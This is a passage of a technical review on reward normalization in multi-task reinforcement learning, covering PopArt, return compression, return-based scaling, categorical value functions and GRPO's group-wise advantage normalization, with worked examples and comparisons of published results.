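Random starts slightly vary the opening of each test game, while human starts use positions that human players reached. The test version of DmLab-30 replaces two tasks with versions the agent never saw in training.

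Poor tuning is unlikely to explain IMPALA's score of 0.3%. Hessel and colleagues used population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent at once and replaces the settings of the worse copies with those of the better ones. With 24 copies for Atari, they searched learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005 and several limits on gradient length, but found no setting that worked with the original rewards.

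The extra value heads do not explain the improvement either. A control agent with one value head per game but no normalization did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, both with clipped and with original rewards.

The rise from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards confirms that limiting each reward does not balance the tasks, because returns still depend on how sparse the rewards are and how skilled the agent is. The DmLab-30 results support the same conclusion. PopArt did better in all three repetitions of that experiment, even though a tanh curve had already squashed the agents' rewards so that none could exceed 5.

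Some of the improvement may have come from a steadier scale within each game as the agent got better, rather than from balance between games. A PopArt agent with one pair of statistics for all games would help separate the two effects, but the published comparison did not include one. The single-task results suggest that balance between games matters more, because PopArt had no overall advantage over clipping when each game had its own network.

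The Atari figures are medians, so scores may still have dropped in individual games. The difference between 110.7% and 107.0% is too small to show that clipping helped the PopArt agent.

### Equal influence is a choice of weights

PopArt does not change which policy is best for a task on its own, just as dividing the task's rewards by a constant does not. Subtracting μ is safe because PopArt subtracts it from the value targets, not from the rewards. Subtracting a constant from each reward could change the best policy, for example by making the agent end episodes sooner.

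However, many agents, including IMPALA, also receive a bonus for keeping their policy random, which encourages exploration. If this bonus has the same weight c in every task, dividing the advantages by σᵢ alters the balance between reward and randomness within each task, just as changing the weight to cσᵢ would. This is usually desirable, because without this rescaling the same bonus would be negligible beside rewards of 1,000 and overwhelming beside rewards of 0.001.

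The outcome does change when tasks compete for a shared network's limited capacity. Suppose a task that receives a fraction x of the capacity reaches √x of its maximum return. The maximum is 1,000 in the game and 1 in the puzzle. The best division of capacity depends on how the designer adds up the two returns:

| What training maximizes | Capacity for the game | Game return | Puzzle return |
|---|---|---|---|
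| Sum of the original returns | 99.9999% | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Sum after dividing each by its maximum | 50% | 707 | 0.71 |
| The same, with the game counted three times | 90% | 949 | 0.32 |

Each row is best for a different objective. Someone who needs the puzzle solved would reject the first row, but if the points were dollars, choosing the second would mean giving up $293 to gain $0.71. Giving every task equal influence suits a benchmark such as Atari-57, where the score counts every game equally and the original point values are arbitrary. It suits a collection of real tasks only if their designer considers them equally important.

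The result also depends on what counts as one task. If a designer lists three similar mazes and one sorting task as four separate tasks, and samples all four equally, the mazes get about three quarters of the influence. Merging the mazes into one task would reduce their share to about half.

Van Hasselt and colleagues saw normalization as a way to separate a gradient's importance from its current magnitude. Once gradients from different sources have similar sizes, a designer can weight them by importance. In the multi-task version, this means multiplying task i's normalized update by a chosen weight cᵢ. Omitting the weights is the same as setting them all to 1.

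Even with all weights equal to 1, PopArt only roughly equalizes the tasks' influence on the policy. It divides by the spread of the returns, but the size of a policy update depends on the advantages. Suppose two tasks both have a scale of 300. In one, the value function predicts nearly all the variation from the state, with a typical error of 10. In the other, outcomes are mostly luck and the typical error is 300. The normalized advantages are then about 0.03 and 1, so the unpredictable task has about 30 times as much influence.

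The implied weights also change with the agent's skill. Suppose two tasks each give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The standard deviation is 0.5 if the agent succeeds half the time and about 0.1 if it succeeds one time in a hundred. PopArt therefore gives a unit of reward about five times as much weight in the harder task. This can help the agent learn from rare successes, but the designer did not choose this weighting.

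### When the spread is near zero or the statistics lag

If all of a task's returns are the same, their standard deviation is zero and the division fails. This can happen at the first update. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe a starting procedure that gives the first target full weight so that arbitrary initial values do not affect the averages, but ν then equals μ² and the scale σ is zero. They recommend a small lower limit on the variance. Hessel and colleagues keep σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000.

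A lower limit on σ prevents division by zero, but updates can still be very large, especially when rewards are extremely sparse. Hessel and colleagues update the statistics at a rate of 0.0003, once for each rollout (a stretch of 20 decisions in Atari). If σ starts at 1 and every return is zero, σ falls to 0.0001 after about 61,000 rollouts, or roughly 5 million frames. Each game contributes about 200 million frames to training, so σ could easily fall this low in a hard game.

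Suppose the agent then earns its first reward of 1. If the statistics update first, as in the original algorithm, the normalized target is at most about 58. Hessel and colleagues instead took the gradient step first and reported that updating the statistics beforehand was not necessary. With their order, the proven limit no longer applies, and dividing the first reward by 0.0001 gives a target of 10,000. Their cap on the gradient's total length would limit the damage, but it would also shrink the contributions of other tasks in the same batch.

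PopArt can also amplify noise when a task's returns have a small spread. Once an agent has mastered a task, its returns may differ only because of randomness it cannot control. PopArt enlarges these differences to the same scale as other tasks' returns, so the mastered task can keep changing the shared weights even though the agent learns nothing useful from it.

The scale rises much faster than it falls. One target of 1,000 can multiply it by ten or more in a single update, but old large targets fade from the average slowly. If the agent gets worse at a task and the spread of the task's returns drops from 1,000 to 10, the old targets still make up half of the measured variance after about 31,000 updates at an averaging rate of 0.0003. Until then, the task's updates are too small, even though the agent needs to relearn the task.

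This asymmetry may explain why PopArt did not help with very small rewards in one experiment. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested A2C on Catch, a game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, the normalized score was 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, both scores stayed near zero. If σ starts at 1 and the rate is 0.0003, σ needs about 46,000 updates to fall to the scale of such small returns, which may be more than the training run included. Luo did not test this explanation.

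PopArt can work with small rewards. In 2019, Hessel and colleagues ran A2C for 5,000 steps on a chain of nine states and multiplied the rewards by different constants. Plain A2C quickly got worse when the rewards were much larger or smaller than usual, while PopArt did better across several orders of magnitude. Luo's result probably differs because of the starting values, the update rate or the amount of training, so it is worth checking that σ has adapted when rewards are small.

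Adam does not reliably make up for small rewards either. Schaul and colleagues found that it made updates from large losses about the same size, but losses below about 1 still produced smaller updates.

Statistics that rise too slowly cause the opposite problem. *Observe and Look Further* suggests this as a reason for PopArt's weak results in its Atari agent, whose training data contained highly rewarding states from the start. Starting with a very large second moment, such as 10,000 or 1,000,000, limits the effect of the earliest targets on the network while the statistics settle, but it also slows early learning in tasks with small returns.

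The most useful record for checking a run is a plot of μ and σ for each task, together with the largest normalized target. If σ sits at its lower or upper limit, normalization has stopped working for that task. The limits vary between implementations. Schaul and colleagues, for example, kept σ between 0.001 and 1,000, so a task whose returns spread more widely than 1,000 would still produce oversized targets.

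### Per-task scaling in recent control research

Researchers who train one network to control many simulated robots still scale each task separately, but often with simpler statistics than PopArt's. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, describe differences in reward size as an "implicit task prioritization". Their agent, BRC, keeps the largest absolute return seen so far in each task, Ḡᵢ, and rescales the task's rewards when it draws them from memory:

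r′ = r · V_max / (Ḡᵢ + λᵢ)

V_max is the largest value that the network can represent, and λᵢ leaves room for the agent's exploration bonus. With V_max = 10, Ḡᵢ = 500 and no bonus, a reward of 5 becomes 0.1. Unlike σ in PopArt, Ḡᵢ never falls, so one lucky return of 5,000 would reduce the same reward to 0.01 for the rest of training.

BRC also uses one output layer for all tasks, rather than a separate value head for each, and gives the network a learned vector, or embedding, that identifies the task. PopArt's correction cannot be applied directly to this design, because changing the shared layer to suit one task's new scale would alter the predictions for all the others. On nine humanoid control tasks, embeddings did better than separate heads at every network size Nauman and colleagues tried.

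In the BRC experiments, return normalization only partly solved the imbalance between tasks. With a squared-error loss, the sizes of errors and gradients still differed widely across tasks. Combining normalization with a categorical value function made learning more even. This function predicts probabilities for a fixed set of possible returns and learns through a cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss for each of the network's raw outputs is the difference between a predicted and a target probability, so its size can't exceed 1 however large the return is. About 60% of BRC's overall improvement came from a larger value network.

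*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trains humanoid robots on many tasks without any reward normalization and relies on categorical predictions of both rewards and values. This shows that per-task scaling is not always necessary, although the evidence comes from a system with several other safeguards, such as averaging over multiple value predictions.

Fixed scales remain an option when researchers can train on each task separately first. *ARROW* (2026) reports that when a single policy was trained on a set of Atari games, the games with high returns dominated and learning on the others suffered. To correct this, it multiplies each game's rewards by a constant taken from single-task runs, from 0.001 in Crazy Climber to 1 in Boxing. The constants keep comparisons easy to interpret and, unlike PopArt's separate statistics, don't require the learner to know which game it is playing. However,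 they don't adjust as the agent improves and its returns change.

Other systems normalize the advantages of each task directly. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks and found that learning was faster with a separate mean and standard deviation for each task than with one pair shared by all ten. With shared statistics, a task with high returns can raise the mean so far that even good actions in another task appear worse than average.

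Balanced updates did not ensure that the agent learned every task. In another experiment, Corrado and colleagues trained one agent to control six simulated robots, normalizing inputs, values and advantages separately for each. When all six received equal amounts of data, the agent made no progress on the four-legged Ant. It learned to control Ant when an adaptive rule gave that robot 40% to 70% of the data early in training. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about language-model agents. Normalizing each task's advantages, it argues, equalizes the scale of the gradients but does not account for differences in how far each task's policy has developed.

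Corrado and colleagues say their method assumes that all tasks are equally important. It directs data to whichever task is furthest from a reference return, usually the best return seen so far. When tasks conflict, they suggest setting lower reference returns for some of them, which makes the intended trade-off explicit.

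## Compressing large returns, or dividing by their spread

PopArt requires a task label for each attempt, and its statistics can lag behind changes in the agent's returns. A fixed formula that shrinks large values avoids both problems, because it converts a return of 1,000 to the same number in every task and at every stage of training. Other methods divide the training errors by a measured scale, or turn value prediction into a classification problem.

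### Square-root compression

Tobias Pohlen and colleagues proposed the best-known formula in *Observe and Look Further*:

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The network learns to predict the compressed value. To build a training target, the agent converts its prediction for the next state back into points, adds the reward, and compresses the sum:

target = h(r + γ · max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

| Value in points | Compressed value |
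|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 10.05 |
| 1,000 | 40.6 |
| 10,000 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,999 |

Above about 10,000 points, the term 0.01z is larger than the square root, and compression never exceeds a factor of 100. The term is there to limit how much the inverse, h⁻¹, can magnify errors. With it, an error of 1 in a compressed prediction becomes an error of at most 100 points.

The formula needs no running statistics, task labels or changes to the last layer, but it only partly balances the tasks. If one network learns a game worth 1,000 points and a puzzle worth 1, the formula reduces the ratio between their values from 1,000 to about 96.

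Pohlen and colleagues proved that the transform preserves the best policy in deterministic environments, which reward clipping does not guarantee. Since h always increases, the action with the highest value also has the highest compressed value. In random environments, their proof that learning converges only covers discount factors below 1 / (0.51 × 100), or about 0.02, but their agent used 0.999.

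### The comparison with PopArt

That agent, Ape-X DQfD, is a variant of DQN that also learns from recordings of an expert human player. It trained a separate network on each of 42 Atari games, and the recordings made up a quarter of every training batch. It beat an average human on 39 games, or 40 with a larger network. In a test on six games, training without compression stayed stable but gave much lower scores.

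Pohlen and colleagues also replaced compression with PopArt, in runs of 40 hours. The agent learned some games but did much worse overall than with compression. They suggest this happened because the expert recordings put highly rewarding states in the batches from the start, so large updates may have damaged the network before PopArt's statistics had adapted.

They did not test this explanation, but a later experiment is consistent with it. Schaul and colleagues compared PopArt with compression on an R2D2 agent that had no expert recordings, and they report no major difference. The Ape-X DQfD result is therefore a good reason to be careful with PopArt when training starts from demonstrations, but weak evidence that compression is better in general.

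Compression nevertheless became the usual choice for Atari agents that learn from the original rewards. Dann and Thangarajah list R2D2, Never Give Up and Agent57 among the agents that adopted it.

### Why compressed values favour safe outcomes

When outcomes are random, compression can change which action looks best. A network trained with a squared error predicts the average of its targets, and here the targets are compressed before the averaging. Consider a choice between a sure 100 points and an even chance of 220 points or nothing:

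| Choice | Mean in points | Mean compressed value | Converted back to points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 100 | 100 | 10.05 | 100 |
| Even chance of 220 or 0 | 110 | 8.03 | 69 |

The agent takes the sure 100, although the gamble yields more on average. It would prefer the gamble only if the prize rose to about 320 points. For losses the preference reverses, because h treats positive and negative values symmetrically. The agent prefers an even chance of losing 220 points to a sure loss of 100, although the gamble loses 110 on average. More training does not correct these choices, because they follow from the correct averages of the compressed targets.

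van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, describe a similar effect when an agent discounts large future values more heavily than small ones. In their example, one action leads to a state worth 1. The other leads to a state worth 2/p with probability p, and otherwise ends the episode, so its expected value is twice as high. With their formula (v + 1)^γ − 1 and γ = 0.5, the safe action is worth 0.41. The risky one is worth 0.62 when p is one half but only 0.13 when p is one in a hundred. The bias is therefore worst for rare, large rewards.

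Agents trained on compressed returns have reached high scores on Atari despite this distortion, possibly because the games contain little randomness of their own. The distortion is a bigger concern in tasks with more randomness, such as card games or trading.

### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues proposed dividing each temporal-difference error by a scale σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) · E[G²]

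Var(R) is the variance of the rewards and E[G²] is the average squared return. Var(γ) is nonzero because the discount factor counts as 0 on the last step of an episode. If γ is otherwise constant and episodes last T steps, Var(γ) is γ²(T − 1)/T², or roughly 1/T when γ is close to 1. The formula approximates the variance of the errors early in training, before the agent has learned to predict returns.

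Suppose a task gives a reward of 10 points on a random tenth of its steps, with episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.99. The variance of the rewards is 9, the average squared return is about 2,000, and Var(γ) is about 0.0097. This gives σ² ≈ 9 + 19.4 = 28.4, so σ is about 5.3, and dividing an error of 10 points by σ gives about 1.9. If every reward were 1,000 times larger, the error and σ would be too, so the scaled error would stay the same.

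Simpler formulas fail in some cases. If a task gives a reward of exactly 5 on every step, the rewards have no variance, but the agent still has large values to learn. The standard deviation of the returns is the same whether values change smoothly from step to step or jump around, even though jumps cause larger errors.

Schaul and colleagues show that dividing by the spread of the agent's actual errors can make learning unstable, although it looks more direct than using rewards and returns. They trained a linear model to output zero for every input. As the errors shrank, the scaling magnified those that remained, until the error suddenly jumped about a thousandfold. The model recovered, but the cycle repeated, so its weights never settled. Return-based scaling avoids this problem because rewards and returns do not shrink just because predictions improve.

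Unlike PopArt, the method leaves the value targets in their original units, so the last layer needs no correction. It uses statistics from the whole run and has no averaging rate to tune. It also doesn't subtract a mean, so learning can be slow when all rewards are far from zero. In Skiing, where every step brings a large penalty, the average prediction could take 500 million frames to become accurate. Starting the network's output at the average return sped this up.

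Schaul and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, with one run and a separate network for each game. Scaling made no meaningful difference when each network learned a single value function, probably because Adam already compensated for the size of the errors. It greatly improved the mean and median scores when each network learned ten value functions with different discount factors. Without scaling, the squared errors typically differed about a hundredfold between discount factors.

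PopArt did almost as well with ten value functions, but its median score was far lower. In Asterix, its scale jumped sharply and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, while return-based scaling stayed stable despite the game's rare penalty of 1,000,000 points. Schaul and colleagues had not tuned PopArt's settings, so tuning might improve its results. These experiments support return-based scaling for a network that learns several value functions of one game, but none of them involved training one network on several games.

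Long memory also has a drawback, because one extreme value can inflate σ for a long time. If a penalty of 1,000,000 occurs once in ten million steps, it alone raises σ to about 316. In a task whose ordinary errors are around 1, the scaled errors would then be around 0.003, and σ would recover only as more data accumulated.

### Logarithms and classification

A logarithm compresses more strongly than a square root. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the DreamerV3 agent, uses a version that also handles negative numbers:

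symlog(z) = sign(z) · ln(|z| + 1)

Taking the natural log of one plus the return turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. If a network averaged these compressed values, an even chance of 220 points or nothing would be worth about 14 points. The agent would then prefer a sure 15, even though the gamble averages 110.

DreamerV3 avoids this by treating value prediction as classification, as BRC does. It assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible returns, called bins, which are spaced further apart as they get larger. If two neighbouring bins are at 147.4 and 402.4 points, a target of 220 becomes a probability of 0.715 on the lower bin and 0.285 on the upper one, because 0.715 × 147.4 + 0.285 × 402.4 ≈ 220. The agent computes a value by averaging the bins in points, weighted by their probabilities, so it values the gamble at 110, its true mean.

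The order of operations therefore matters in any agent that combines logarithms with classification. If the code averages the bins' logarithms and then converts the result back to points, the preference for safe outcomes returns. The encoding of targets also matters, because rounding 220 to the nearest bin would turn it into 147.4. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the usual categorical loss gives biased values, and proposes a version that builds the exact target into the loss.

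*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) removed parts of its agent one at a time and found that the classification loss was crucial. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) introduced Newt, a single agent for 200 control tasks. Newt combines classification with a logarithm so that one output layer can cover the rewards and values of every task.

BRC, the agent of Nauman and colleagues, divides each task's rewards by the largest return so far instead of taking a logarithm, and uses evenly spaced bins. In one experiment, they trained it on 26 Atari games with little data per game, using either a separate network for each game or one network for all of them. The mean score, where 1 is human level, was 0.667 with separate networks and 0.849 with the shared one.

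Although the mean rose by 0.18, the shared network scored lower on 15 of the 26 games. Its score fell from 960 to 105 in Bank Heist and rose from about 0 to 45 in Boxing. The human score in Boxing is only 12, so that one game accounts for about 0.14 of the rise in the mean. The published table also lists the same score for Ms. Pac-Man and Kung-Fu Master when each game has its own network, which is probably a copying error in one of them.

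It is also hard to tell how much of an agent's multi-task success comes from how it handles values. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Newt with MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict future states and rewards but does not plan ahead, on Newt's benchmark with 10 million training steps and five runs. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks. Even a simpler agent without the learned representation matched or beat Newt in the four groups where it was tested. The agents differ in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about classification itself, but it shows that Newt's way of handling values is not enough to make an agent the best on these tasks.

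### When rewards grow as play advances

All these methods were built mainly to handle differences between tasks. Dann and Thangarajah studied differences within a single task, where an agent has to play well for small rewards before it can reach large ones. Their game, Ponglantis, starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis once the player has scored 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times larger.

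The PopArt agent made no real progress beyond Pong. As soon as it began to reach Atlantis, the large rewards raised its normalization scale, and the errors from Pong became too small to learn from. A DQN with square-root compression made some progress in Atlantis. When Dann and Thangarajah reduced the jump in rewards to about 100, the compressed agent did much better, but PopArt learned reliably only with a jump of about 10. All the agents improved steadily when the order of the two games was reversed, which confirms that the growth in rewards was PopArt's main problem.

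Compression has limits too. Both agents essentially failed at Exponential Pong, where each point the player scores doubles the next reward, up to about a million. The compressed agent predicted well at low scores but never learned accurate values beyond about 7 points. Whenever it began to score higher, large errors at high scores disrupted what it had learned about low ones, and it then reached high scores too rarely to learn their values.

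A logarithm would shrink the later rewards further, but at a value of 1,000,000, an error of 0.1 in the compressed prediction would be an error of about 100,000 points. BRC has a different weakness, which is that its bins can be too wide for small rewards. They are 0.2 apart on a scale from −10 to 10, so once a task has produced a return of 5,000, each bin covers 100 points. An opening stage worth 10 points then takes up a tenth of one bin.

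Dann and Thangarajah's own solution, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into bands that double in width (1, 2, 4, 8 points and so on) and learns a separate value for each band. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two bands and 87.5% of the third, so it becomes (1, 1, 0.875, 0, …). No part exceeds 1, and the agent can recover the full value by multiplying each band's value by the band's width and adding the results. Training gives the bands similar weight, so large rewards cannot dominate small ones. The agent learned to beat the computer in Exponential Pong. On six standard Atari games, it clearly beat both alternatives in three, including Video Pinball, but lost to compression in Centipede.

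### What each failure looks like in a run

| Method | Failure | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root or logarithmic compression | Bias against risky gains | Predictions, converted back to points, stay below the average return from the same states, and the agent keeps choosing safe, low-paying options |
| Return-based scaling | One extreme reward inflates σ | σ jumps once and falls very slowly, while the task's scaled errors stay near zero and its score stops improving |
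| Classification | Bins do not fit the returns | Probability piles up in the last bin, or nearly all of a task's returns fall into one or two bins |
| Any of these, or PopArt | Rewards grow during the task | The score rises until the agent reaches a richer stage, then falls back, often repeatedly |

Averaging the error over the whole task can hide the last of these failures. Dann and Thangarajah found it by plotting the error, as a percentage of the target's size, separately for each score the agent had reached. In Exponential Pong, PopArt's errors began to spike once the agent reached middling scores.

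## Dividing by the spread within a group: the advantage in GRPO

PopArt, compression and return-based scaling all change how a value function learns. GRPO has no value function and normalizes the rewards themselves. In *DeepSeekMath*, one round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a group of G answers to each one from the current model.
2. Score every answer with a reward.
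3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Use the result as the advantage of every token (a word or part of a word) in that answer.
5. Adjust the weights to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable.

Step 5 also includes PPO's limit on probability ratios and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. PPO systems for language models typically subtract this penalty from the reward. GRPO adds it to the loss instead, so the normalization does not affect it.

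### Why GRPO drops the value function

A value network uses a lot of memory and computation, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that it is also hard to train for language models. The reward usually arrives only at the last token, while PPO needs an accurate prediction at every token. The group's mean reward estimates the model's success rate on a prompt without extra training. If two of eight answers are correct, the success rate is probably near 25%.

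Comparing answers within a group also suits learned reward models, which *DeepSeekMath* used for scoring. Developers usually train these models on comparisons between answers to the same question, so the scores are more meaningful for comparing answers to one question than for comparing answers to different questions.

The drawback is that every token in an answer shares one baseline. For this reason, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept PPO and its value function in *SocialRL* to train models to hold long conversations. By the sixth turn of a negotiation, one attempt may be close to agreement and another close to collapse. Suppose the expected reward at that point is 0.9 in the promising attempt and the group's mean is 0.55. If the promising attempt ends with a reward of 0.7, its later turns did worse than expected, but GRPO still gives them a positive advantage. Wang and colleagues derive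 that this mismatch makes the gradient noisier, especially in long conversations.

### Advantages for right-or-wrong rewards

When an automatic checker can verify the answers, the reward is often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of the G answers are correct, the group's success rate is p = k/G, which is also its mean reward. A correct answer lies 1 − p above the mean and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance is

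p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

and the standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it gives the two advantages:

correct answer: (1 − p) / σ = √((1 − p) / p)

wrong answer: −p / σ = −√(p / (1 − p))

The table shows the results for groups of eight.

| | 1 correct | 4 correct | 7 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| With division: correct answer | +2.65 | +1.00 | +0.38 |
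| With division: wrong answer | −0.38 | −1.00 | −2.65 |
| With division: mean absolute advantage | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Without division: correct answer | +0.875 | +0.50 | +0.125 |
| Without division: wrong answer | −0.125 | −0.50 | −0.875 |
| Without division: mean absolute advantage | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

A lone correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, but this does not mean that nearly hopeless prompts dominate training. The other seven answers in the group get −0.38 each, so the average absolute advantage is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group.

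Division raises the relative weight of groups whose answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. For a group of eight with one correct answer, it raises the mean absolute advantage from 44% to 66% of an even split's, a factor of about 1.5. The shift can be stronger in larger groups. In a group of 64, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 7.9 after division, and the group's relative weight rises fourfold, from 6% to 25% of an even split's.

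These figures use the standard deviation that divides by G. Some software divides by G − 1 instead, which lowers 2.65 to 2.47 but scales the advantages in all groups of eight by the same factor.

### Why the update still depends on the spread

Dividing by σ does not make every prompt's update the same size. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the update for a prompt with right-or-wrong rewards is

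σ · (s₊ − s₋)

Here s₊ is the average of ∇ log π over the correct answers and s₋ is the average over the wrong ones. The difference s₊ − s₋ points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones, and σ sets how far the weights move in that direction.

Before the division, the advantages of the k correct answers add up to k(1 − p), which equals Gσ². Dividing by σ leaves Gσ, and averaging over the G answers leaves σ. The wrong answers contribute −σ in the same way. Without the division, the two contributions would be σ² and −σ².

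In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the spread within a group, σ. DAPO, another variant, keeps the division but discards groups in which σ is zero.

| Method | Treatment of σ | Update for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by it | σ · (s₊ − s₋) |
| Dr. GRPO | Does not divide | σ² · (s₊ − s₋) |
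| DAPO | Divides, and discards groups where σ = 0 | σ · (s₊ − s₋) |

The identity is exact for any group size, but it covers only the treatment of σ. It applies to the first update after the answers are sampled, and it leaves out the penalty for drifting, averaging over answer length, and the clipping of probability ratios.

Bay and Yearick used these formulas to estimate how dividing by the spread would change each problem's share of the total update on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with published solve rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. Problems with a solve rate below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the update without division and 24.7% with it. The share from problems with solve rates between 40% and 60% would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%.

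Those estimates assume very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, division raised the extreme problems' share only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because small groups often contain no correct answer or no wrong one. A problem with a 50% solve rate needs 11 answers to reach 95% of its large-group update, while one with a 5% solve rate needs 69.

The simulation gave each of its 6,000 prompts a separate one-number policy. After 150 steps, the average solve rate of the hardest quarter had risen to 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. The gap's size depends on the step sizes, because σ is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. The policies also share no weights, so progress on one prompt can't interfere with another.

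In a real network, the length of s₊ − s₋ also varies between prompts, so a task can dominate even when its values of σ look ordinary. The gradients that Wu and colleagues measured suggest that this can happen.

### Multiplying a task's rewards changes nothing

Suppose a designer replaces every reward r in a task with ar + b, where a is positive. The group's mean μ becomes aμ + b, and its standard deviation σ becomes aσ. Subtracting the mean removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a, so every advantage stays the same.

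When half the attempts in a group succeed and half fail, a game that rewards success with 1,000 points and a puzzle that rewards it with 1 therefore both produce advantages of +1 and −1. PopArt achieves the same balance, but GRPO needs no task labels. GRPO also computes its statistics afresh for every group, so they can't lag behind the model's progress.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes any priority the designer meant to express through the reward. Suppose passing a security test earns a reward of 10 because it matters ten times as much as a trivia question, which earns 1. If one of eight answers passes, the mean is 1.25, the standard deviation is 3.31, and the successful answer's advantage is (10 − 1.25) / 3.31 = 2.65. One correct answer out of eight to the trivia question has the same advantage. To give the security task more weight, the designer can multiply its advantages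 after the division or include more of its prompts in each batch.

Dividing by the spread also keeps the balance between the rewards and the penalty for drifting from the reference model the same when all rewards are rescaled, so only the penalty's coefficient can change it. Without the division, multiplying all rewards by 10 would make the penalty ten times weaker in comparison.

Normalization preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards within a group. If three answers earn 0, 1 and 10, the answer that earned 10 stays far ahead of the other two. Reward clipping, by contrast, would treat 1 and 10 alike. When a reward combines several terms, such as correctness and a smaller term for format, their weights also still affect the differences between answers, although normalization can distort the balance between them.

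GRPO loses the absolute size of the reward differences within a group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, division keeps only the sign of the difference. Rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages, −1 and +1, as rewards of 0 and 1. In a trading task, a prompt with one dollar at stake affects the weights as much as one with a thousand.

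Dividing by the spread is a particular problem when small differences in reward are mostly noise. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but an imperfect reward model scores four of them 0.70 and the other four 0.72. After division, their advantages are as large as if four had been right and four wrong. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when a learned reward model gave dense, noisy scores. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

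*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tests a different case, in which a right-or-wrong checker makes errors. Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and reversed a random 10% of the checker's verdicts. Two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that an accurate checker gave. Hou explains that such errors turn the average reward into 0.8r + 0.1, where r is the average reward from an accurate checker, and that GRPO cancels both the 0.8 and the 0.1.

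That explanation is only partly right, because GRPO divides by the spread of the noisy rewards, not the spread of their averages. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, the noisy rewards still have a standard deviation of 0.5. A truly correct answer gets an advantage of +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, which averages 0.8, so the expected update is 20% smaller. Adam can compensate if the updates for all prompts shrink equally, but not if one task has a much less reliable checker than the others.

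The cancellation also depends on the size of ε, a small constant that most code adds to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. If ε is 0.0001 and a task gives a reward of only 0.0001 per success, a group split evenly between successes and failures has σ = 0.00005, and its advantages shrink from ±1 to ±0.33.

### The objective that division implies

The goal of training is to raise the average success rate. Subtracting the mean leaves this goal unchanged, but dividing by σ changes it. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) derived the new objective for right-or-wrong rewards.

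From here on, p is the model's true success probability on a prompt. Without division, the average update for that prompt is proportional to ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest. In a very large group, the measured standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the average update becomes

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) is 1 / √(p(1 − p)), so by the chain rule GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), averaged over the prompts, instead of the gradient of p.

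Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the objective approximately the log odds of success. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers in each group, makes it approximately the logarithm of p. The table compares how much each objective increases for a small gain in p.

| Method | Objective for one prompt | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
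| Subtract the mean only | p | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 2 arcsin(√p) | 2 | 4.6 |
| Divide by the variance | log(p / (1 − p)) | 4 | 21 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 2 | 20 |

These weights can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose one change to the shared parameters would raise the success rate on task A from 50% to 60%, and another would raise it on task B from 5% to 12%. The first change raises average success more, but it raises 2 arcsin(√p) by only 0.20, compared with 0.26 for the second.

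Small groups weaken this effect. Davis and Recht also derived the exact objective for a finite group. With eight answers, their formula gives a weight of about 1.9 at p = 0.5 and 2.5 at p = 0.05, so the harder prompt counts 1.3 times as much, down from 2.3 times in very large groups. The change on task A then counts for more again, at about 0.19 against 0.17. Raising ε also moves the objective back towards the plain success rate.

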